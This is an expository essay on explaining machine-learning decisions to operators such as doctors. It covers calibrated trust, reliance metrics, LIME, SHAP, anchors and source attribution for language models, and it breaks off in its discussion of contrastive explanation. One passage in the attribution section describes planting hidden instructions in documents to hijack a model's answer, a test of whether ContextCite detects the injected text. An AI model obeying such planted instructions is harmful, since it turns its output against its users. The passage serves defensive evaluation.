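# Explaining machine-learning decisions to the people who must act on them: local surrogate methods, social-science accounts of explanation, and the evidence on trust

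## Explanations, operators and calibrated trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns models that advise human decision-makers. In hospitals, banks and child-protection agencies, a model produces a score or a recommendation, and a doctor, loan officer or caseworker makes the decision and is accountable for it. Research on automation calls these people operators.

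An emergency doctor's screen might put a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 78 percent and recommend treatment. She has examined the patient and has doubts. The model combines more laboratory values than she can keep in mind, but it has access only to what is in the record. She has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the advice or override it. The screen might also show an explanation, a short list of inputs with the patient's lactate level and heart rate at the top. The list helps her if it makes her more likely to follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If it only makes her more comfortable with every score, she will follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

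### The basic terms

A model is a black box when the people who use it cannot follow its workings. It may be too complex, like a neural network with millions of parameters, or secret, like a fairly simple formula that a company keeps to itself. A readable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a points score that adds two points for fever and one for age over 65. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training by a separate method. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and is the kind the doctor has in front of her. It often takes the form of feature weights, which are numbers for how much each input counted for or against the prediction.

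A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does. A prediction can be wrong even when its explanation has high fidelity. A perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken score lists the inputs that led to the mistake, which might let a doctor spot the error or might make the error look well reasoned.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is the act of following its advice. Overreliance is when an operator follows wrong advice, and underreliance is when an operator rejects correct advice. Researchers use the term complementary performance when the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which is the usual reason for keeping a person in the decision.

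### Calibrated trust

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning reached the clinic. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987. In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, synthesised the work since then into an account that much later research builds on. They began with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Wong and colleagues describe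 both failures in medicine. Clinicians override many medication alerts because so few of them matter, and radiologists read images less well when they rely too heavily on computer-aided detection.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, calibrated trust is the diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

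They add two properties that matter to someone deciding a single case. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability barely changes their trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function in use at the present moment, or only to the whole system over the long run. A doctor who knows that the sepsis model is right on 80 patients in 100, and trusts it to exactly that degree on every patient, has good calibration overall but no resolution. She is right about the model's overall accuracy, which she could have learned from a sentence about its track record, but she cannot catch any of its errors. A local explanation might add resolution by giving her a reason to trust this score less than the last one.

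Their first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also recommended showing people the automation's past performance and simplifying its algorithms. They acknowledged that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can tell when to trust it.

### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

Lee and See placed trust and reliance at different points in a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Factors such as workload, perceived risk, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect this sequence. A doctor may trust a model but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because she trusts her own judgement even less.

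Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. A typical one, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), asks people to rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI". The answers don't show whether people followed the AI's advice. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues suspect that some of the conflicting results on transparency come from confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behavior. They compare two studies that both used the word "trust". Lai and Tan defined it as the share of cases in which people followed the model, and reported that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude with a survey scale and found no effect. Scharowski's team also cites a 2003 experiment in which people rated some decision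 aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

The questionnaires are imperfect even as measures of attitude. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most common one on 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems in use. Its designers meant it to measure a single quantity, but the answers reflected two, trust and distrust.

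How closely trust ratings match behaviour depends on how the relationship is studied. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations across people and found them quite low on average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425, so ratings account for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. It also reports negative correlations within separate explanation conditions, which makes the pooled figure hard to rely on. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied on AI more.

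Trust does have some bearing on behaviour. Lee and See read the research on automation as showing that people tend to rely on systems they trust and reject those they do not. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines this relationship in single decisions. Participants rated their trust after one problem, and the researchers looked at what they did on the next. The researchers expected high trust to go with more acceptance of the advice and more overreliance, and low trust with more underreliance. If they are right, a trust rating could predict how much advice people will take without predicting whether they take the right advice.

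*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows the danger of choosing an explanation by its trust rating. Participants judged from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale and accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, which is no better than accepting every recommendation. People gave higher trust ratings when they saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised than when they saw four similar plates. But when the advice was wrong, the same people answered correctly 48 percent of the time with the list and 63 percent with the similar plates.

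### A worked example: 100 cases

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) sets out how reliance relates to accuracy in yes-or-no decisions. The number of correct decisions an operator makes is the number of right recommendations she follows plus the number of wrong ones she overrides. Suppose the sepsis model is right on 80 of 100 patients, and the doctor works through all 100 once without explanations and once with them.

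| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 76 | 15 | 91 | 76 + 5 = 81 |
| With explanations | 79 | 19 | 98 | 79 + 1 = 80 |

Suppose too that her trust rating goes up. The explanations have then worked by several common measures, since she trusts the system more, follows it more often and rejects only one good recommendation instead of four. But she also accepts four more wrong recommendations and only three more right ones, so her accuracy falls from 81 to 80. The model alone would have scored 80. If she alone would have scored 70, the pair had complementary performance only before the explanations were added.

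An operator who overrides fewer recommendations also has less room to do well. With nine overrides, she can end with anywhere from 71 correct decisions, if all nine recommendations were right, to 89, if all nine were wrong. With two overrides, the range shrinks to between 78 and 82. The more advice people follow, the closer their accuracy comes to the model's own, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) also points out.

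Accuracy alone can also mislead in the opposite direction. A colleague who cannot tell good advice from bad might follow three quarters of each, accepting 60 of 80 right recommendations and 15 of 20 wrong ones. He is correct on 65 patients. If persuasive explanations lead him to follow 95 percent of each, he accepts 76 right recommendations and 19 wrong ones, and is correct on 77 patients. He is correct on 12 more patients but no better at spotting errors, and the hospital would have done better still by always taking the model's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), therefore separate the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Their benchmark is what a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task.

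Guo and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance without defining the appropriate kind. Later researchers mostly defined it as following advice if and only if it is right. But a doctor at the bedside does not know which advice is right. If all she has is the track record, her best policy is to follow all 100 recommendations, and 20 of those decisions will count as overreliance although she has made no error of judgement. A count of overreliance is therefore of little use in judging an explanation unless it is compared with what people did without the explanation.

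Agreement is ambiguous in another way, since some of the 76 correct recommendations the doctor followed were for patients she would have treated anyway. Many experimenters therefore ask for a decision both before and after showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the more precise measures this design allows. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent first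 answer, and that giving one can anchor the second. The participants in 20 of the 22 reviewed studies were lay people or crowd workers, so the numbers may not apply in a hospital.

### Three uses of an explanation

The doctor's use of an explanation is only one of several, and success means something different in each.

Hospital staff can audit the model before putting it into service. They might go through explanations for several hundred past patients and notice that the score depends heavily on which ward ordered the blood test. They have weeks to test that suspicion against the data, and can send the model back to its developer. Explanations that are often slightly off may still be useful to them, because they are looking for patterns and can confirm what they find by other means.

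Deciding one case is harder because the doctor has only minutes and may not learn the outcome for days. A flaw that shows up across hundreds of explanations can be invisible in any one of them. Here the explanation succeeds if she makes better decisions with it than with the score alone.

The third use is answering the person affected. An applicant refused a loan wants to know why, whether the bank had its facts right, and what would change the result. The applicant is owed a true answer even if the refusal was correct, and an explanation could provide one without making the loan officer more accurate. Evidence that explanations help auditors or satisfy applicants therefore does not show that they help operators, who are the main concern in what follows.

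### Four views of what would help

Researchers disagree about what the doctor should see beside the score. Some would give her a local account of what counted in this prediction, which LIME and related methods produce by fitting a simple model around the single case. Others, who draw on the social sciences, would explain the output as people explain things to one another, by selecting a few causes to show why the model gave this output rather than the one she expected. A third group would stop explaining black boxes to her and give her either a readable model or one that has done well in rigorous tests. A fourth group holds that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets her check the answer with less effort than working it out herself.

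## Local surrogate methods: LIME and its relatives

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, makes the best-known argument for showing operators what a model weighed. People know things about their own field, and they can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction if they understand the reasons behind it. With only a score, they have nothing to compare their knowledge with.

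Suppose the emergency doctor's patient, whose predicted risk of sepsis is 78 percent, had a seizure shortly before the blood test. Seizures raise lactate by themselves, and the record does not mention this one. The doctor knows about the seizure but can't tell whether it matters, because she doesn't know how much the score depends on lactate. If the explanation lists lactate as the most influential input, she has a specific reason to discount the score, but if lactate hardly counted, the seizure gives her no reason to override it.

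Ribeiro and colleagues add that accuracy on test data cannot replace this check, because test data often share the flaws of the training data. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model could do well in testing by using that number and then fail on new patients. This problem would be hard to spot from raw predictions but obvious to anyone who saw "patient ID" listed among the reasons.

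The argument depends on wrong predictions having visibly bad reasons, but one of the paper's examples shows that they sometimes don't. Google's Inception network, an image classifier, labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, a sensible feature to use. The paper concludes that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". That is fair if the task is to vet the network, but an operator who had to act on this one label would have gained confidence in a wrong answer.

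### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model that is too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. LIME fits a simple model, the local surrogate, to the complex model's outputs near that case and presents the surrogate's coefficients as feature weights. "Model-agnostic" means LIME works with any model, since it only has to send inputs and read outputs.

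LIME first describes the case in terms a person can read. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words but would be useless in an explanation. For the explanation, LIME represents the original input x as a row of ones and zeros, x′, each showing whether a readable component, such as a particular word, is present.

Next, LIME makes altered copies of the case. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many components to keep, then which ones, and switches off the rest. It converts each altered row z′ back into an input z that the black box accepts, and records the output f(z). With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one image classification by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

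Copies that resemble the case should count for more than copies that have lost most of their components. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight from a proximity kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance measure, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The user has to choose σ, and changing it or drawing a new set of random copies can change the explanation.

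LIME then fits the surrogate g, a weighted sum of the components, so that it comes as close as possible to the black box's outputs on the altered copies. The measure of closeness is a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

A surrogate with 200 coefficients might fit well, but it would be too complex to use at a bedside. LIME therefore allows at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME selects features with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. The simulated tests in the 2016 paper used K = 10.

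The general objective combines the two demands:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of permitted surrogates, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the lowest sum of loss and penalty. In the linear version, Ω is zero for surrogates with at most K coefficients and infinite for those with more, so K is a hard limit. G could also contain short decision trees, with depth as the penalty.

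A linear surrogate will fit poorly if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the black box on the altered copies of that case and showing the user the result.

### Text, images and tables

LIME defines components, and switches them off, differently for different kinds of data. In text, a component is a word, and LIME switches it off by deleting it. In an image, a component is a super-pixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour), and LIME greys it out.

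Tabular data is harder to handle, because a patient's blood pressure can't be absent. The standard LIME software divides each numerical column into ranges and draws replacement values according to how common they are in the training data. A component counts as present if its value in the altered copy falls in the same range as in the original. The explanation then has entries such as "age between 28 and 37".

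Doctors and loan officers would mostly encounter the tabular version of LIME, but researchers tested it less than the others. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, found that most of the literature concerned the image explainer. They applied the tabular one to four models that used Australian weather records to predict whether it would rain the next day. The usual accuracy measures let them compare the models but didn't show how any of them reached a prediction.

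The choice of components also limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no selection of super-pixels will identify the tint as the reason, since it covers the whole image.

### A two-symptom example

With only two components, the calculation fits on a page. Suppose a model estimates the probability of flu from fever and cough, and the patient has both. It outputs 0.9 with both symptoms, 0.4 with fever only, 0.3 with cough only and 0.1 with neither. Let the kernel weight halve each time a symptom is removed.

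| Fever | Cough | Model's output | Kernel weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| yes | no | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| no | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

The surrogate has a constant b, a coefficient w₁ for fever and a coefficient w₂ for cough. LIME chooses them to minimise

1·(0.9 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5·(0.4 − b − w₁)² + 0.5·(0.3 − b − w₂)² + 0.25·(0.1 − b)²

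The solution is w₁ = 0.50, w₂ = 0.40 and b = −0.03. The doctor would see fever with a weight of 0.50 and cough with a weight of 0.40. With K set to 1, she would see only fever, still at 0.50.

Fever raises the model's output by 0.6 when the patient has a cough (from 0.3 to 0.9) and by 0.3 when the patient does not (from 0.1 to 0.4). The coefficient of 0.50 is a weighted average that counts the 0.6 twice as heavily, because the copies with a cough are closer to this patient. Cough adds 0.5 with fever and 0.2 without, and the same weighting gives 0.40.

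The two coefficients don't show that the symptoms reinforce each other. On its own, fever adds 0.3 to the starting output of 0.1, and cough adds 0.2, so without an interaction the output for both would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. A doctor who suspects that the cough is only the patient's old smoker's cough would want to know the model's output without it, which is 0.4. Using the coefficients, she might subtract the cough's 0.40 from 0.9 and get 0.5 instead.

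### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP, the most widely used relative of LIME, replaces LIME's hand-picked kernel with one derived from game theory. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods produced explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature. They then looked for the numbers that would satisfy some reasonable requirements.

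Their answer was the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes as each one joins. The change depends on which features are already there, so average it over every possible order. For a feature i among a set F of features, this comes to

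φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all the groups of features that could already be in place.

Fever and cough can enter the flu model in only two orders. If fever comes first, it adds 0.3 and cough then adds 0.5. If cough comes first, it adds 0.2 and fever then adds 0.6. The averages are 0.45 for fever and 0.35 for cough. With the base value of 0.1, they add up to exactly 0.9.

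Lundberg and Lee call that exact sum local accuracy, and they add two more requirements. Missingness means a feature absent from the case gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its weight must not fall. They proved that Shapley values are the only weights of this additive form that satisfy all three requirements. LIME's weights for the flu patient fail local accuracy because they and the constant add up to 0.87.

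Shapley values are also the solution of a LIME-style regression with a different kernel. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, gives infinite weight to the full case and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on both. Among the remaining copies, it gives most weight to those with nearly all or nearly none of their features. The first pair of values, 0.50 and 0.40, and the second, 0.45 and 0.35, come from the same four outputs and differ only because the two methods weight those outputs differently.

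*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP's uniqueness theorem assumes a value function, the rule for what the model's output would be if only some features were known, and that the choice of rule has its own consequences. The theorem therefore doesn't establish SHAP as the one correct explanation. The flu example supplied those outputs, but with the sepsis model someone has to decide how to treat an unknown lactate level. One could average the model's output over the lactate levels of all patients, or only of patients whose other readings resemble this one's, and the two averages may give different weights. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second kind of average but suggest the first as a simplification that is easier to compute.

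### Anchors

Two years after introducing LIME, its inventors criticized it and proposed an alternative in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). They objected that a set of weights does not show which other cases it applies to. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME correctly assigned "not" a positive influence on the predicted sentiment, but a reader might wrongly assume that "not" also has a positive influence in a sentence containing "not good".

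An anchor is an if-then rule that nearly guarantees the model's prediction. In the film review example, the rule is that if the text contains "not" and "bad", the model predicts positive. To measure a rule's precision, the method makes altered copies of the case that all satisfy the rule, then calculates the share that receive the same prediction as the original. A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. Its coverage is the share of altered copies that satisfy the rule when they are made without requiring them to.

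The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates in each round. It queries the model only as often as needed to rank the candidates with reasonable confidence. It returns the qualifying rule with the widest coverage.

Suppose the flu model predicts flu whenever its output exceeds 0.5. "Fever" alone is then not an anchor, because the model does not predict flu when the cough is missing. If half of the altered copies have a cough, "fever" has a precision of 50 percent, while "fever and cough" has a precision of 100 percent. The second rule shows the doctor that the model needed both symptoms, which she could not see from the weights. Unlike the weights, however, it does not show her that fever counted for more.

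Some of the rules in the paper would interest an auditor. One lending model predicted a bad loan for any applicant with a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested included the conditions "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using that model in bail decisions would be unfair.

A study compared anchors with LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw one or two explained predictions, then predicted what the model would do on new cases or answered "I don't know". For a model that predicted income, students who had seen one LIME explanation answered on 89 percent of the new cases and were right in 68 percent of those. Students who had seen one anchor answered on only 43 percent but were always right, and took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. After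 a second explanation, however, students were right slightly more often with LIME (89.9 percent, against 87.4 with anchors). On one of two tasks that involved questions about a picture, students were slightly less accurate with LIME than with no explanation (57.5 against 61.5 percent), but reached 93 percent with anchors.

These students learned to predict what the model would do, and some learned to recognize when they could not. An operator already has the model's prediction and needs to know whether it is right. Someone who can predict that a model will reject every applicant with a score below 650 may still not know which of them would have repaid.

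Anchors are also least helpful in close cases. When the income model gave a man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the rule needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. It showed little except that almost any change would tip the prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases. They also thought that two anchors with opposite predictions were unlikely to apply to the same case. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for four kinds of model on each of its datasets and found such conflicts in every combination of model and dataset. The least accurate models tended to have the most conflicts.

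### What the 2016 experiments tested

A person who wants to judge a whole model can't read an explanation for every case, so the LIME paper includes a procedure for choosing which ones to show. It is called SP-LIME, for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property it relies on. SP-LIME computes explanations for a large set of cases and puts the absolute weights in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A feature's overall importance is the square root of its column's total. The user chooses how many cases to see, and SP-LIME picks them one at a time, each time taking the case whose features not yet shown have the greatest total importance. Finding the best possible selection would be computationally intractable, but the total importance of the features shown this way is always at least 63 percent of what the best selection would achieve.

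Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review of a book or DVD, so they knew which words were important. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words.

They then used simulated users to test whether LIME could help an operator decide whether to trust a single prediction. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. The simulated user read LIME's weights, removed the untrustworthy features from the surrogate's sum, and rejected the prediction if the result flipped. LIME separated good predictions from bad ones better than three other methods did, on both sets of reviews and with every type of black box. The test shows that the weights contain enough information for the task.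 But the simulated user knew exactly which features were bad, read every explanation and made no arithmetic mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of what a doctor would do with the same list in a few minutes.

The paper's three experiments with people all concerned the model as a whole. Two of them used messages from online newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on these messages labeled 94 percent of held-out messages correctly, but for poor reasons. The word "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. To see how well the classifier really worked, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject, and it labeled only 57.3 percent of them correctly. A second classifier, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, was less accurate on the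 newsgroup messages (88.6 percent) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0 percent).

In the first experiment, workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 per condition, compared two classifiers side by side. They saw six-word explanations of each classifier's predictions for six documents, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the other classifier had higher test accuracy. They did best with LIME explanations of documents that SP-LIME had selected. This is good evidence because a general suspicion of algorithms would not have helped anyone pick the better classifier. However, every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

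In the second experiment, the researchers asked workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten documents and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. That produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers knew nothing about machine learning or about the web pages used for the final test. Accuracy on those pages rose over the rounds, and rose more when SP-LIME chose the documents. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them picked 174 of the about 200 words removed along a typical path through the rounds.

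In the third and most famous experiment, the researchers used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They built in this flaw deliberately to test whether people would notice it. Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, looked at ten predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. They said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

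| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is the stronger result because it records a correct diagnosis. The drop in trust is harder to interpret. The study had no good classifier for comparison, so students who had become more sceptical of everything would have produced the same numbers. It also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

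In all three experiments, participants audited a model rather than deciding whether one particular prediction was right. The paper opens with the example of a doctor deciding about one patient, but its evidence from human subjects supports the use of LIME by the people who vet a model before the doctor sees it.

### Tracing a language model's answer to its sources

Researchers have since applied local surrogates to language models, which often write their answers from documents supplied with the question. For example, a doctor might ask a system a clinical question, and the system would retrieve guidelines and case reports before answering. Before relying on the answer, she would want to know which passages it came from.

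Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer that with a method very close to LIME. It deletes random subsets of the sentences in the supplied documents and records how probable the original answer remains each time. Unlike LIME, it uses no proximity kernel, so every subset is equally likely to be drawn and has equal weight. A sparse linear surrogate, fitted with the lasso, then predicts the log-odds of the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), based on which sentences are present, and its coefficients become the sentences' scores. The surrogate predicts log-odds because a linear model of the probability itself can go below zero or above one, as the flu surrogate did.

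The approach takes little computation when an answer depends on only a few sentences. In one example, two of the source text's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and 32 deletions were enough to find them. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each separately, so a linear surrogate was adequate.

ContextCite's scores identify the sentences that caused a model to write something, whether or not they support it, whereas ordinary citations are meant to point to support. If a model misreads a dosage table, there may be no supporting passage to cite, but ContextCite should surface the table, and a doctor could then see the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this kind of checking with the language model in the doctor's place. Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the top-scoring sentences than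 when given the entire text. The researchers also planted hidden instructions in the documents to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95 percent of cases. Neither test required a person to make a decision, and the 2016 tests of single predictions didn't either.

ContextCite needs the probability of the answer, which many commercial models do not provide. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead delete parts of the input, have the model write a new answer, and score how similar it is to the original answer. This score replaces f(z) in LIME's loss. Because each query costs money, they use roughly ten altered copies per component, where LIME by default uses thousands, and delete only a few components at a time. They score whole sentences first, then break the important ones into phrases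 or words. In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) built the method into an open-source toolkit, partly because doctors may want to know what a model's advice is based on before they make a diagnosis. Plain LIME is also still a standard baseline for closed models, as in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026).

Other researchers have tried to avoid fitting a new surrogate for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text. Some of the model's attention components are much better guides than others, so they use a set of deletions to learn how far to rely on each one. Explaining a new answer then requires no further deletions. They also trace a final answer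 back to the reasoning that the model wrote before it. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends this tracing to long conversations with AI agents, working back from a statement to its source and then to that source's own source. ContextCite scored better on every measure and with every model when used in this way than when run only once.

As in the flu example, if two passages matter mainly in combination, separate scores will misstate what each one does. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that surrogates have no guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of text interact. They estimate a simpler quantity, the effect of removing each piece on its own from the full text, which for the flu patient would be 0.6 for fever and 0.5 for cough. They prove a bound on the error, and the number of model evaluations needed to reach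 a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the text. The proof assumes that the effects of higher-order interactions shrink quickly. Their measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this assumption.

Even an accurate measure of how much removing a passage changes an answer can mislead someone who is checking that answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined cases where the model had already learned a fact in training. Deleting the passage that states the fact then changes little, so the passage gets a low score although it supports the answer. They trained models further on cybersecurity texts and compared the rankings of passages before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 for ContextCite and three other methods. They also adapted the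 methods to detect whether the model had already learned a passage, but the best result was 52 percent correct, where guessing gives 50. A doctor who reads only the highest-scoring passages could therefore miss the guideline that confirms the answer, and she could not tell from a low score whether the guideline was irrelevant or already known to the model.

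## The social-science account: contrastive, selective and social explanations

Whatever the user wants to know about an output, LIME and similar methods list the features that contributed to it and how much each one contributed. People seldom explain things to one another like that. If a colleague asks the emergency doctor why she is treating a patient for sepsis and not for dehydration, he expects to hear one or two findings that dehydration would not account for. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such exchanges for decades, and some computer scientists think explanations of a model's output should follow the same pattern.

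The best known of them, Tim Miller, first checked whether his field was using this research at all. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen presented work that could have been tested against data on human behaviour, but ten of them reported no such test. The paper's subtitle, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", borrows from a book about programmers who design software for themselves. Miller and his co-authors argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find helpful. Their survey was small, and they called it illustrative. LIME was among the papers that drew on no social science, although they praised its inventors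 for learning from experiments with people.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four findings. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They select one or two causes out of many. They find explanations that give causes more satisfying than those that give probabilities. They also treat explanation as a social exchange, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

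Most of these studies concern events such as car accidents and school fights, so Miller needs a further argument to apply them to software. He cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human explanations from them. Even if an explanation meets that expectation, it may not help people tell a right score from a wrong one.

### Why this rather than that

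The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. If one person says the tyre was the cause and another says it was the drink, Lewis thinks they may agree about the history but be interested in different parts of it.

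Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, attributes this difference in interest to people asking different questions. In a famine in India, the drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Lipton uses the term "foil" for the alternative that the questioner has in mind. One event can have two correct explanations because people compare it with different foils.

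Lewis and Lipton disagreed about what a good answer must contain. Lewis asked for a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton replied that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. Lipton therefore required an actual difference, meaning that the answer must cite a cause of the event and the absence of anything corresponding in the history of the foil.

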